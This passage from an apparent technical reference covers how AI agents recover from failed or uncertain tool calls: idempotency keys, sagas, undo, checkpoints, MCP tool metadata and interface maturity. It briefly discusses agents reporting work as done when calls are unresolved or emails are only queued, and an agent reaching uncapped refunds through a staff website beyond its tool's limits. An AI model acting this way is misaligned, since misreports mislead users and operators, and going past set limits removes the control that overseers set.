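Saved errors cause a different problem. *error handling in api idempotency* (2023), a developer's blog post, quotes documentation from the payment company Stripe, which saves the first reply under a key even if that reply is a 500 error. Repeating the call with the same key is safe, but it returns the same error each time and doesn't get the customer charged. Using a new key would risk a second charge unless the host can establish that the first attempt did nothing.

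### Who should create the key

The models in LIMBO were good at reusing keys, but other experiments suggest that this ability is fragile. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a timed-out call, its valid key and, in some tests, a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered with the right key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the useless key a "candidate recovery key", compared with 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

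Models do worse when they write programs instead of calling tools one by one. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs in which an agent's program failed after making some of its changes and the agent then rewrote the program. They estimate that about a quarter of these recoveries left some harm, usually a repeated effect. They had one small model continue 17 of the runs under a rule that identified each operation by a key the model chose. This didn't noticeably reduce the harm, because the model gave the same operation a new key each time it rewrote the program. They also cite the Rubicon study, in which agents changed the key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

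The host could instead compute the key from the contents of the call, so that identical calls get the same key. Trofimov and Novikov checked this method against 30 harmful recoveries. It would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of them, depending on how strictly it compared the calls. But in 30 runs, most of them harmless, it would also have matched repeats that the job required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it.

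The same thing would happen in the shop if customer 4127 bought a second $60 part on the same day. A key computed from her number and the amount would make the new payment look like a repeat. So the key should come from the shop's own record of what the payment is for, such as the order number and the item. The host should create the key once and save it before the first attempt. If the main agent passes the job to a sub-agent, AWS recommends giving the sub-agent the same key or one derived from it.

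The model never has to see the key. This avoids both the trouble with labels and the `-retry1` problem, and it adds little work, because the host already fills in the customer's identity the same way.

The host must also handle its own crashes. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) proposes that the host save a record of each attempt before sending it. After a restart, any attempt with no recorded result has an unknown outcome, and by default the software holds it until an operator decides what to do. If three calls were in flight and the operator lets them all run again, at most three duplicates can result, and the log shows who made the decision.

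### What a tool's errors should state

These experiments suggest that the most important entry in a tool specification's section on errors is whether the call took effect, and that "unknown" has to be a possible answer. If a tool returns only "error", the model has to guess. LIMBO's misleading 500 errors show how often models guess wrong, particularly weaker ones.

The next entry is whether to retry. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a retry is justified if the original key still protects the call, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without any effect and can't take effect later. A lookup that finds nothing doesn't prove either of these.

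| What happened | Did it take effect? | What the host should do |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rejected the request, perhaps for a bad amount | No, and it never will | Correct the request and send it with a new key, or stop |
| The service was too busy to accept it | No | Send it again with the same key after the stated wait |
| The call timed out or the server gave an unexplained error | Unknown | Send it again with the same key, or query its status |
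| A batch stopped halfway | Partly | Resume with the same key, or send only the missing items |
| The call repeats one that already worked | Yes, the first time | Return the saved result and stop |

For the last row, it helps if the API marks its reply as a repeat. *Idempotency keys @ Crunchy*, a developer's account of adding keys to an API, describes a response header for this purpose. Without such a header, an agent might count a single payment as two.

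The status query needs as much care as the error. It should take the operation's number and distinguish a call that is still running from one that has failed for good. If the service can't do that, the specification should at least state how long a request can stay in flight and how far lookups lag behind. Agents use this information. When Li removed the statements about lag from LIMBO's tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%.

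For the $60 charge, the tool might return this:

```json
{
  "error": "no_reply_from_payment_company",
  "took_effect": "unknown",
  "retry": "same_key_only",
  "retry_after_seconds": 15,
  "key_valid_until": "2026-12-02T14:00:00Z",
  "operation_id": "ch-5521",
  "status_tool": "get_charge_status",
  "status_final_after_seconds": 210,
  "ask_person_after_seconds": 600
}
```

MCP has no standard fields for most of this, so the shop would put it in an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. The host can act on nearly all of it without the model. The host waits 15 seconds, sends the charge again with the saved key and stops as soon as it gets a definite answer. Automatic retries are reasonable here because the key protects them, whereas the retries that did so much damage in LIMBO had no such protection.

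The last field specifies when to escalate. If the outcome is still unknown after ten minutes, the host should pass the charge to someone who can see the payment company's records. If a service offers neither keys nor a final status, the host should escalate without retrying, unless a duplicate would be harmless.

An error message shouldn't overstate what the software can do. One safeguard in LIMBO checked the records before any repeat call and told the model that it did. With this safeguard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator about delayed calls in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate on those calls rose from 50% to 71%. The model now relied on the safeguard's check, which was no better than its own at detecting requests still in progress.

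Finally, the host shouldn't let an agent report a job as completed while one of its calls is unresolved. The agent can truthfully tell the customer that the shop is confirming her payment.

### How far to trust the numbers

One researcher, Li, ran LIMBO in simulated services. Li's paper promises the code and data only on publication, so other people may not have been able to check the work. Because Li caused the faults deliberately, the 56% is the duplicate rate among delayed calls, and the experiment doesn't show how often real payments are delayed like that. The twelve kinds of job contained only about 35 calls where a fault could be introduced, so the margins of error are wide. For example, GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of delayed calls, but the plausible range is 13% to 42%.

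Even so, Astra's result is hard to reconcile with Li's conclusion that only the API matters for this fault, because Grok 4.7 duplicated 72% of the same calls. Astra seems to have been more likely to stop or ask the operator, which is right when there is no key. A better model can evidently avoid many of these duplicates, but it can't complete the task without help.

The models probably did better than they would in practice, because they were told to do everything exactly once and most real requests don't say that. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could settle and from 58% to 71% for delayed calls. Li also added several of the analyses after seeing the first results, including the tests of waiting and of keys on every write. But neither the proof nor the argument for keys depends on these numbers.

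Li cites three studies from about the same time, all of which found that blind retries are dangerous. Sun tested five models on software jobs and found that they retried blindly about half the time, unless they had a status query or a stable key. The frontier models in LIMBO did so far less often, perhaps because of differences in the models or the instructions. IdempotencyBench reached a similar conclusion about stable keys, but it used scripted agents instead of real models.

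In the third study, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) are more optimistic about checking. They gave one model a wrapper that checked the records before any retry and attached a key. When faults were most frequent, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% of runs on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. However, they had instructed the unprotected agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so almost any precaution would have looked good. They also did only 25 runs of each kind. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked and never retried did slightly better than one that checked and then retried, with duplicates in about 20% of runs instead of 28%.

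None of these studies used live services. A shop can run a small version of the test in its payment company's test system. It sends a charge, drops the reply, sends the charge again with the same key and counts the payments. It should then repeat the test with both requests sent at the same time, since a server that looks up the key and saves it in separate steps might process both.

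## Reversing a workflow that went partly wrong

Most jobs need several tool calls, and a job can fail even when every call gets a clear answer. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, which puts the trip 100 euros over budget. The software then abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller loses 900 euros.

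The airline and the hotel both did what the agent asked. Each price on its own was within the budget, so a rule that checked one call at a time would have allowed both. Reserving the money before each call, as with the shop's refunds, could have blocked the hotel booking. But the traveller would then have had a flight she couldn't refund and only 600 euros for somewhere to stay. The agent needed both prices before it bought anything. If it couldn't get them, it should have booked the hotel first, because it could cancel the hotel.

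### How a saga works

A database can group several changes into a transaction and then keep either all of them or none. No such transaction covers an airline and a hotel, which keep separate records. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for jobs that can't run as one transaction. A saga splits the job into steps and pairs each step Tᵢ with a compensation Cᵢ, a second action that offsets the first. If step j fails, the software compensates for the finished steps in reverse order:

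T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to a trip with five bookings: a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, a plain saga cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight to Berlin.

The sequence of reversals matters when one step depends on another. Suppose a shop's agent gives a customer store credit and then places an order that spends it. The agent has to cancel the order before it can take back the credit, because the credit has been spent. SagaLLM records these dependencies, partly so that if a hotel is full, it can replan only the affected bookings rather than the whole trip.

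A compensation leaves effects that a database rollback would not. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and it may have turned another guest away while the booking stood. A saga also needs a working compensation for each step, but cancelling the 900-euro flight brings no refund.

### Eight ways for outside effects to go wrong

Trofimov and Novikov list eight anomalies, which are patterns where the effects left in the world don't match how the workflow ended.

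| Source of the problem | Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown outcome | Duplicated effect | The agent repeats a payment that had already worked |
| Unknown outcome | Missing effect | The workflow finishes on the assumption that a payment worked, but it didn't |
| Unknown outcome | Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment without knowing whether it happened |
| Workflow structure | Residue | The agent abandons a trip, but the flight stays paid for |
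| Workflow structure | Premature effect | A job offer goes out before a manager approves it, and the manager then refuses |
| Workflow structure | Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room whose reservation the agent later cancels |
| Contact with others | Conflicting effects | Two coding agents publish incompatible changes to the same file |
| Contact with others | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws |

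When the host doesn't know whether a call worked, it can repeat the call, carry on as if it had worked, or try to reverse it. Each choice can cause one of the first three anomalies. Waiting avoids those anomalies but leaves the job unfinished.

The list leaves out bad plans, such as booking the wrong city, and tools with false labels. Trofimov and Novikov don't claim to have proved it complete. It's still useful as a checklist because different failures need different remedies. For example, an idempotency key prevents duplicates but would not have helped the traveller.

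### What 98,291 MCP tools declare

To prevent these problems, software needs facts about each tool, such as which other tool reverses it. Trofimov and Novikov examined how much of this information MCP servers declare. On 27 July 2026, they copied the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 distinct servers. They requested a tool list from all 9,234 servers that had a remote address, without running any tools. Of these servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and together they returned 98,291 tools.

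One publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and filled in all four of MCP's behaviour annotations on every one, so the results look quite different when its tools are excluded.

| Share of tools that | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Have at least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| Have all four | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| State whether a tool that can make changes is destructive | 12.9% | 11.7% |
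| Are marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Many developers set the destructive label on read-only tools, where it has no meaning, which is why so few tools have a usable one.

Even a tool with all four annotations would lack most of the information a saga needs. An agent would have no standard way to learn that a hotel's `cancel_room` tool reverses `book_room`, that cancelling is free until Friday, or that the hotel can hold a room without payment. A developer can put these facts in the tool's description, but then every host has to handle them separately for each tool. An experimental MCP feature from November 2025 lets a client check on a long-running task, which helps when the outcome is unknown, but it can't undo a finished task.

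The census covers only remote servers that responded, and servers that people run on their own machines may differ. It also measures declared rather than actual behaviour, so some tools may filter out duplicates without declaring it.

### Acting first and undoing later

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed action. Their system lets the agent act, shows the user what happened and offers an undo. For web APIs, it looks up the reverse call in a table. If the table has no entry, a language model writes the reverse call, and the system records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may get each new reversal wrong once. A developer who can't accept that can fill in the table beforehand and limit the agent to the calls in it.

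GoEX offers two ways to reverse database changes. The model can write a reversing command, which GoEX tests on a small mock copy of the database, or GoEX can keep the transaction open until the user accepts the result. Keeping the transaction open guarantees that the database can return to its earlier state, but it slows the database and can make other users wait. For files, GoEX can use git to restore an earlier version. When an action can't be undone, GoEX instead limits which services the agent can reach. Patil and colleagues published no measurements of how often the undo works.

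SagaLLM has been tested more, though not on cancellations. Chang and Geng used four planning problems. In one, a family must coordinate airport pickups and cooking for a 6 p.m. Thanksgiving dinner, and then a flight due at 1 p.m. is delayed until 4 p.m. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended, halved the time allowed for the drive to the airport and moved dinner to 6:30. SagaLLM keeps the constraints and each person's position outside the main model's context, returns everyone to the last saved state and plans again from there. This is a sensible fix for a model that loses track of constraints, but the tests involved no real airline and used models from early 2025.

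STRATUS, a system that repairs faults in cloud services, comes closer to real undo. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, require every action to have an undo. The system refuses actions that lack one or replaces them, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. It then repairs the service in short transactions:

1. It records the service's current state and scores how serious the fault is.
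2. It runs up to 20 commands and adds each change to a stack.
3. It scores the service again. If the score is no worse, the changes stay.
4. If the score is worse or the service has crashed, it works back down the stack and undoes each change, latest first.

The score is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. In one example, a repair with a faulty software version raises the score from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS reverses it and the score returns to 15. Since STRATUS undoes any transaction that leaves the service worse, the service should never end up worse than when STRATUS started.

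In tests with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on two sets of cloud-repair problems. Chen and colleagues attribute much of its success on complex problems to its ability to undo a failed repair and try another.

The guarantee assumes that each undo restores the earlier state exactly and that no other agent is making changes. Exact undo is unusually easy on cloud platforms, because an operator describes the setup she wants and the platform works towards it, so STRATUS can often undo a change by resubmitting the old description. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an application's own data and its interactions with outside systems are harder to restore. The guarantee also covers only how each transaction ends. If a repair shuts down every copy of a service for three minutes before STRATUS reverses it, customers still lose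 service for that time.

### Holding an action back

It is often safer to delay an action than to reverse it. These are four ways the trip agent could do so:

| Technique | What the trip agent does | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | Reads both prices and finds that they total 1,600 euros | A price may change before the agent books |
| Dry run | Asks the airline's system to test the booking without making it | The airline has to offer this, and the last seat may go in the meantime |
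| Hold with an expiry | Reserves the seat and room for a day, then confirms or releases both | The hold may run out first, and other customers can't book meanwhile |
| Staging | Queues the confirmation email until the bookings are settled | Later steps can't use a reply to an email nobody has sent |

STRATUS uses dry runs where it can. These catch commands that the platform would reject, but not a new software version that starts normally and crashes ten minutes later. Patil and colleagues suggest that more services should offer dry runs and show the user a preview to approve.

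A hold suits the trip best because it also fixes the price. The agent would hold both bookings, add up the cost and release them without paying. In some jobs, however, the agent can't postpone acting. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating for someone has to make an offer to learn how the other side responds.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine staging with compensation. Their software sits between the agent and its tools, and treats each action according to whether someone can reverse or delay it:

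- It runs reversible actions, such as a refundable hotel booking, at once and compensates for them if the workflow fails.
- It delays actions that it can apply later, such as some file changes, and discards them if the workflow fails.
- It holds irreversible actions, such as emails, until the workflow is ready to finish.

While an email is waiting, Atomix reports it to the agent as queued. The host should make sure the agent doesn't tell the user that the email has been sent.

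Atomix also checks that no earlier work on the same records is still unfinished. Suppose one agent is cancelling an order while another changes its delivery address, and both read the order before either acted. In a simulation with four agents, overlaps like this caused about five conflicts per run without protection and none with Atomix. Locking the order only during each call hardly helped, because the second agent's plan was already out of date by its turn.

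To test the holding of irreversible actions, Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 workflows that should have ended without sending an email, and another 500 that should have sent one. Every method delivered all 500 valid emails. These are the results for the other 500:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
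| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled | 300 |

The saga did badly because no compensating action can unsend an email. Two other methods, including one that reserves first and confirms later, also sent no emails by mistake, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row is a reason for caution because people disagreed about many such labels when Waghmare and Sufi sorted tools into classes R0 to R4.

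Mohammadi and colleagues also ran simulated retail jobs with GPT-4.1 in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 jobs without leaving duplicates or other residue. It completed 16 with checkpoint restoration and at most two with each of the remaining methods, including the saga. The researchers built their own simplified versions of the rival methods, so a mature saga product might do better. The result suggests that checkpoints can work well when the job has no irreversible steps.

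### Why restoring the agent doesn't restore the world

A checkpoint is a saved copy of some state that software can return to later. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes between the agent's context, which is the conversation and results it is working from, and the state of the outside world. The host can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but this does not undo outside actions the agent has taken since then, such as sending an email.

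Restoring only the context can make matters worse. If the host returns the agent to a point just before it paid a bill, the agent's context no longer contains the payment, and it may pay again. This caused some of the 200 mistaken emails sent under the checkpoint method. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes ACRFence, a system meant to stop attackers from exploiting this. It logs irreversible effects, and after a restore the software must either reuse the recorded result or treat what follows as a separate branch. A restore could also revive withdrawn permissions, so the host should keep its record of calls and permissions where restoring a checkpoint can't overwrite it.

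Some systems restore more than the context. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent and its working environment to the same earlier point, but keeps notes from the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it. This suits a coding agent whose files are all inside a sandbox, an isolated space that the host controls, but the airline's records are outside any sandbox the host could restore.

Going back to the start is also wasteful. Suppose a user changes the date of an event after the agent has researched venues, booked one and drafted the programme. Zhai and colleagues' method takes the agent back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact inverse, in this case the booking. The agent keeps its research, cancels the venue and plans again from there. In 1,008 simulated runs, the method produced results about as good as a full restart, with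 14.6 times fewer wasted steps.

### Can everything be made undoable?

Many more actions could be made reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay turned a permanent deletion into a recoverable one, and STRATUS does much the same with files. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model can't make an action easier to reverse once it has happened, so the improvement has to come from the tools. For example, a service can add a cancellation operation, or a developer can move the irreversible step to the end of the workflow. An organisation that controls both the agent and the systems it changes can make much of a workflow reversible in these ways.

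Some of the optimism about reversing workflows depends on what counts as undoing an action. Patil and colleagues give deleting a sent Slack message as an example, and Zhai and colleagues count a follow-up correction as compensation for an email. Both are useful, but neither can undo the disclosure of information.

Restoring an old copy can also erase other people's later edits, as in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that shows a later edit as a conflict and asks the user to choose. Its interface also labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. In a study of 37 people, users felt more in control of recovery with this interface than with a chat window. The agent's results were the same in both, so the study measured users' confidence, not successful recoveries.

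Reactions by outsiders are even harder to reverse. If a supplier buys materials because of an offer, withdrawing the offer doesn't undo the purchase, and the agent may never find out about it. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only protection is to control who can see the offer before it is final.

Compensations can fail too. The hotel's cancellation system may be down, or the free cancellation period may have ended. A compensation is also a tool call, so it needs its own idempotency key and a permission that is still valid. If the agent made the booking with a five-minute token, that token will have expired when it tries to cancel the next day. The host therefore needs a way to get new permission for the reversal. It should also confirm that the original call took effect before reversing it.

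Holding back irreversible actions doesn't fully solve the problem when a workflow has two of them. If it has to send a bank transfer and a signed contract, Atomix releases one and then the other. The transfer may go through and the contract may fail, with no way to recall the money. Preventing this would require the bank and the contract service to both support preparing their actions first and then finishing them together, and most services don't. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which action went through.

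That record matters for any workflow that can't be fully reversed. Atomix classifies an abandoned workflow as clean, leaked or unresolved, and reports leaked and unresolved workflows to an operator. The trip would be unresolved, with 900 euros outstanding. A person could ask the airline for a credit or look for a hotel under 600 euros.

### How far existing systems have got

Workflow products already provide retries and saved progress, and developers can build sagas on top of them. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, these products don't delay outside effects until conflicting work has finished. Tallam finds that existing authorisation policy engines can only allow or deny a request, and that they decide each request separately. They can refuse a hotel booking, but they can't order software to reverse a flight that the agent has already booked. His architecture adds six responses: pause,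 escalate to a person, narrow the permissions, modify the request, defer it or roll back a completed action. He bases his criticism of existing engines on how they work, not on a survey of companies, and the measurements he reports cover permissions, speed and audit records, but not rollback.

Researchers haven't given reversal much attention either. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. It finds that these works focus more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it, and it calls rollback the rarest capability. Many of the works had no reason to include rollback, because the collection covers benchmarks and document-retrieval methods as well as agents that act. The paper also describes the collection as a map of a chosen area, not a full count, so it is better evidence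 of what researchers study than of how many companies can reverse an agent's work.

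## Why missing or weak interfaces hold back agents

The system that the agent calls has to provide undo, as well as most of the controls in the earlier cases. If a hotel gives outside software no way to cancel a booking, a workflow product can't add one. Integration maturity is how far an organisation's systems offer documented, permissioned, testable and reversible interfaces.

A missing interface can stop an agent from doing a job at all, while an agent with a weak interface can do the job but shouldn't be left unsupervised. Better models help a lot with missing interfaces and much less with weak ones.

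### Eight tests of an interface

Asking managers whether their systems are "ready for AI" reveals little about maturity. A developer can learn more by testing one operation at a time. For a shop's refund API, the tests might be these:

| Property | The API passes if |
|---|---|
| Documented operations | A request written from the documentation alone works |
| Stable identifiers | Order 718203 is still the same order after the customer changes her name |
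| Scoped access | A token for reading orders fails when it tries to issue a refund |
| Test environment | A developer can issue a refund without moving real money |
| Idempotent writes | Two requests with the same key produce one refund |
| Status queries | After a lost reply, the API can report whether the refund happened |
| Logs | An investigator can find the person and the agent behind the refund |
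| Undo | The shop can cancel a refund before the money leaves |

An interface can do well on some tests and badly on others. Railway's older `volumeDelete` endpoint, for example, had documentation but no undo.

### A ladder from screens to reversible APIs

The ladder below turns those tests into a rule for how much an agent may do. It is this reference's own arrangement of the controls in the earlier cases, not an industry standard, and nobody has tested it.

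| Rung | What the system offers | The most an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen only | People sign in and click, and other software has no way in | Read, through a view-only account |
| 2. Readable API | Documented reads, stable identifiers and read-only access | Draft a change for a person to make |
| 3. Controlled writes | Narrow write access, a test environment, idempotency keys, status queries and logs | Act after a person approves the call |
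| 4. Reversible writes | All of the above, and an undo that someone has tested | Act alone within limits |

Drafting needs stable identifiers because each draft has to refer to exactly one record. "Refund Maria Silva's lamp" may match two customers, and the person who carries out the draft may not notice. Idempotency keys belong on the third rung because approval doesn't prevent a double payment if the reply gets lost and the agent retries.

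Each operation has its own rung, because the same order system may let staff reverse a change of address but not a refund. A workflow can't be on a higher rung than its least mature operation. If the agent can reverse a change in the order system but can't unsend the email announcing it, a person should still approve the email.

The ladder is too strict for small refunds. Refunds never fully reach the top rung, yet the shop may reasonably let an agent issue small ones alone within its budgets. Like the reversibility classes, the ladder doesn't measure severity. It also doesn't measure the agent's reliability, and an agent that often picks the wrong order shouldn't act alone on any rung.

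### What organisations report about their own systems

Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) reports results from the company's 2026 Connectivity Benchmark, a survey of 1,050 IT managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, conducted in October and November 2025. On average, the managers estimated that 27% of their APIs were ungoverned. Only 54% of the organisations had a central governance framework with formal oversight of their agents. Old or incompatible systems were named as a hurdle by 37%, compared with 42% for legal, compliance and security risks and 41% for a lack of expertise.

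Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports on a survey of 501 senior managers and executives in the United States whose organisations were at least piloting agents. 67% called integration too costly and complex, and 72% said they lacked unified, accessible data. Only 48% considered their technology infrastructure prepared for agents, though infrastructure still ranked second for preparedness among the seven areas surveyed. Business processes ranked last, with 21% prepared and only 5% highly prepared, so a company might have excellent APIs without having worked out what agents should use them for.

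The sponsors have a commercial interest in this subject. Salesforce's MuleSoft business sells software for connecting and governing APIs, and the announcement promotes it as part of the solution. Deloitte advises companies on this kind of change. Its digital arm also contributed to the Salesforce survey, so the two are not fully independent.

In a third survey, 40% of 1,000 technology decision-makers called integration their biggest challenge (Salivio, 2026, *AI ambitions collide with legacy integration problems*). NashTech, which sells software development, paid for the survey. The results also show how much answers depend on who gives them, since 63% of senior leaders thought their custom software projects had exceeded expectations, against 39% of mid-level managers, who are closer to the work.

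None of these surveys tested an interface. The 27% is an average of managers' estimates, and managers can't easily count APIs that nobody tracks. Respondents may also have named hurdles that didn't stop a project. To show that weak interfaces stop projects, a survey would have to compare what agents do at organisations with strong and weak interfaces.

### Evidence from deployed agents and government audits

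For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed the developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. In 5 of the 20 case studies, connecting to old systems under existing security and compliance rules limited what the agent could do or where the team could deploy it. Seven teams had trouble testing their agents thoroughly, and five found that errors grew as tasks became more complex. Integration was therefore a common problem, but not clearly the main one.

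The teams' solutions resemble the lower rungs of the ladder. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write bug reports for engineers. The team also put a wrapper API, a simpler interface in front of an existing one, between the agent and the production systems. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the user. Across the survey, 68% of agents ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in. This is at most indirect evidence of weak interfaces, because teams also limited steps to control errors and delays.

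The five cases may understate the constraint. Pan and colleagues studied agents that had reached at least a pilot, which excludes companies whose systems blocked a project at the start. The sample also leans towards the researchers' professional networks and the Americas, and the study's funders included Accenture and SAP.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies for Congress. Its July 2025 report, *Information Technology*, covers 69 old federal systems and identifies the 11 most in need of modernisation. Eight of the 11 use outdated programming languages, seven have known security vulnerabilities and four run on unsupported hardware or software. Because GAO singled out the worst cases, these proportions don't describe government systems in general.

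Replacing such systems is slow. Agencies had finished modernising three of the ten critical systems that GAO flagged in 2019 by February 2025, according to *GAO Reconfirms Federal IT Must Be Modernized*, a summary by the campaign group Citizens Against Government Waste. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization* reports that only three agencies had documented plans that followed best practice. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80% of it on running existing systems, according to a GAO podcast (2025).

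Some agencies get money for replacements. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that about $1.03 billion had been invested in 68 projects by June 2025, an average of about $15 million each. Eleven of them had saved a total of $13.5 million, and 24 expected to save $1.06 billion eventually. An agency that waits for modernisation before it uses agents may therefore wait years.

GAO's audit assessed the age and security of these systems, not their APIs. A program in COBOL, a business language from around 1960, can have a good interface in front of it, and a new web application may have none. Age is a warning sign, but determining whether a system has a good interface would require the eight tests.

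The most direct evidence that interfaces affect agents comes from desktop software. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave the same agents the same tasks on four successive releases of six applications. The agents worked through each release's programming interface, so only the software changed. They did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all 12 pairings of two models with six applications. On QGIS, a mapping program, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 33% of tasks with the oldest release and 65% with the newest.

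One task was to map countries by economic output, grouped into equal intervals. In the old version of QGIS, the agent had to build eleven intervals from poorly documented commands and failed after 33 turns. The new version has a single command that takes the interval width, and the same agent succeeded in 11 turns. The developers had made these improvements for human users. The tasks involved files on one computer, so the results concern what agents can do, not what an organisation can safely permit.

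### Turning existing APIs into tools

Many organisations already have APIs that developers wrote for other programs. *From REST to MCP* tested how many of these an agent could use with no hand-written code. Companies often describe REST APIs, the usual style of web API, in a machine-readable format called OpenAPI. The researchers built AutoMCP, a program that turns such a description into an MCP server with one tool for each operation, and ran it on 77 APIs. They tried 2,190 of the resulting tools and counted a call as working only if the API accepted it and they could confirm the intended effect.

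Before any repairs, 1,666 calls worked, or 76.0%. Every sampled call worked for 59 APIs, while all or most calls failed for 15 of the other 18. A single wrong line in a description could disable an entire API. The most common fault was missing or incorrect instructions for signing in, which caused all 151 Stripe calls and all 81 GitHub calls to fail. Other descriptions had an incomplete server address or omitted something the API required in every request.

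The researchers then added a repair step that compares the description with the provider's documentation and has GPT-4.1 write a small correction where they disagree. With the repaired descriptions, 2,063 calls (94.2%) worked, and the number of fully working APIs rose from 59 to 67. More than half of the additional working calls came from Stripe and GitHub, so the number of fully working APIs is probably a better guide to what another company could expect.

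Three of the 19 corrections were wrong. In two, the documentation didn't contain the real server address, and the model filled in a placeholder instead of leaving the fault for a person to fix. The repairs also broke ten calls that had worked before, by requiring a login where the API did not always need one. So someone should check each correction, which takes far less time than writing a server from scratch.

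The sample favours good candidates because it included only APIs with a machine-readable description. An undocumented stock system that a company built for itself in 1998 would not have qualified.

AutoMCP mostly addresses the test for documented operations. A successful call can still use a token that gives access to the whole account, and sending the same call twice may create two payments. With AutoMCP, the developer pastes the API's credentials into a settings file, so the generated tools can do whatever those credentials permit.

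Servers written by people often have the same weaknesses. The researchers examined 87 official MCP servers that relied entirely on REST APIs. Of these, 64 offered every tool by default with no setting to remove some, and only three added controls such as rate limits or response cleaning. Developers were selective about which operations to include, however. In the 42 cases where the researchers could compare a server with its API, the median server offered 19% of the API's operations, and servers were less likely to include deletions, permissions or account settings.

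AutoMCP imitates this with a filter for sensitive operations, but the filter removes an operation only if all its labels are on the sensitive list. A deletion that also has an ordinary label, such as data storage, can get past the filter.

### Can agents use the screen instead?

A computer-use agent works from screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard, so it can operate software that has no API. If such agents are good enough, missing interfaces may not hold anyone back for long.

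Agents that work through the screen have become fairly capable. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with agents that type commands, on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent completed 48.2%, often because the command-line agents lacked a command for the job. When the researchers added missing commands, command-line success rose to 69.3%. They used the task checkers to guide those additions, so that figure may be somewhat high. Still, the results suggest that agents do better with a programmatic interface than with the screen, but only when the interface has the commands they need.

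Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, found even less difference. When they gave the same models the same operations through a screen and through an API, the scores were within four points of each other on all four sets of tasks, and were higher through the screen on two. However, the tasks were navigation and marking objects in images, and the researchers had built the screens for the agents, so an insurer's claims system with forty tabs would be a harder test. The paper also cites a 2026 evaluation by NeoCognition, in which the strongest agents did at least as well through screens as through APIs.

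Capable agents also seem to use the screen heavily when they have a choice. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), which lets agents mix the screen with typed commands, GPT-6 Astra scored highest of four models and made about 73% of its calls to the screen. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which even strong models used the available MCP tools in only 36.3% of tasks. It also cites work suggesting that adding tools carelessly can make a screen agent worse.

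A shop might build a refund tool with a $100 cap but leave the agent signed in to the staff website, where refunds have no cap. The agent could then issue a larger refund on the website without trying to evade the cap. The cap works only if the shop removes the agent's access to the website or applies the same limit there.

*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) contrasts agents that use the same on-screen interface as people with those that have privileged back-end access. Using the shared interface has one advantage, which is that the agent meets the safeguards developers built for people, such as a confirmation sent to a customer's old email address or the 48-hour delay in Railway's dashboard.

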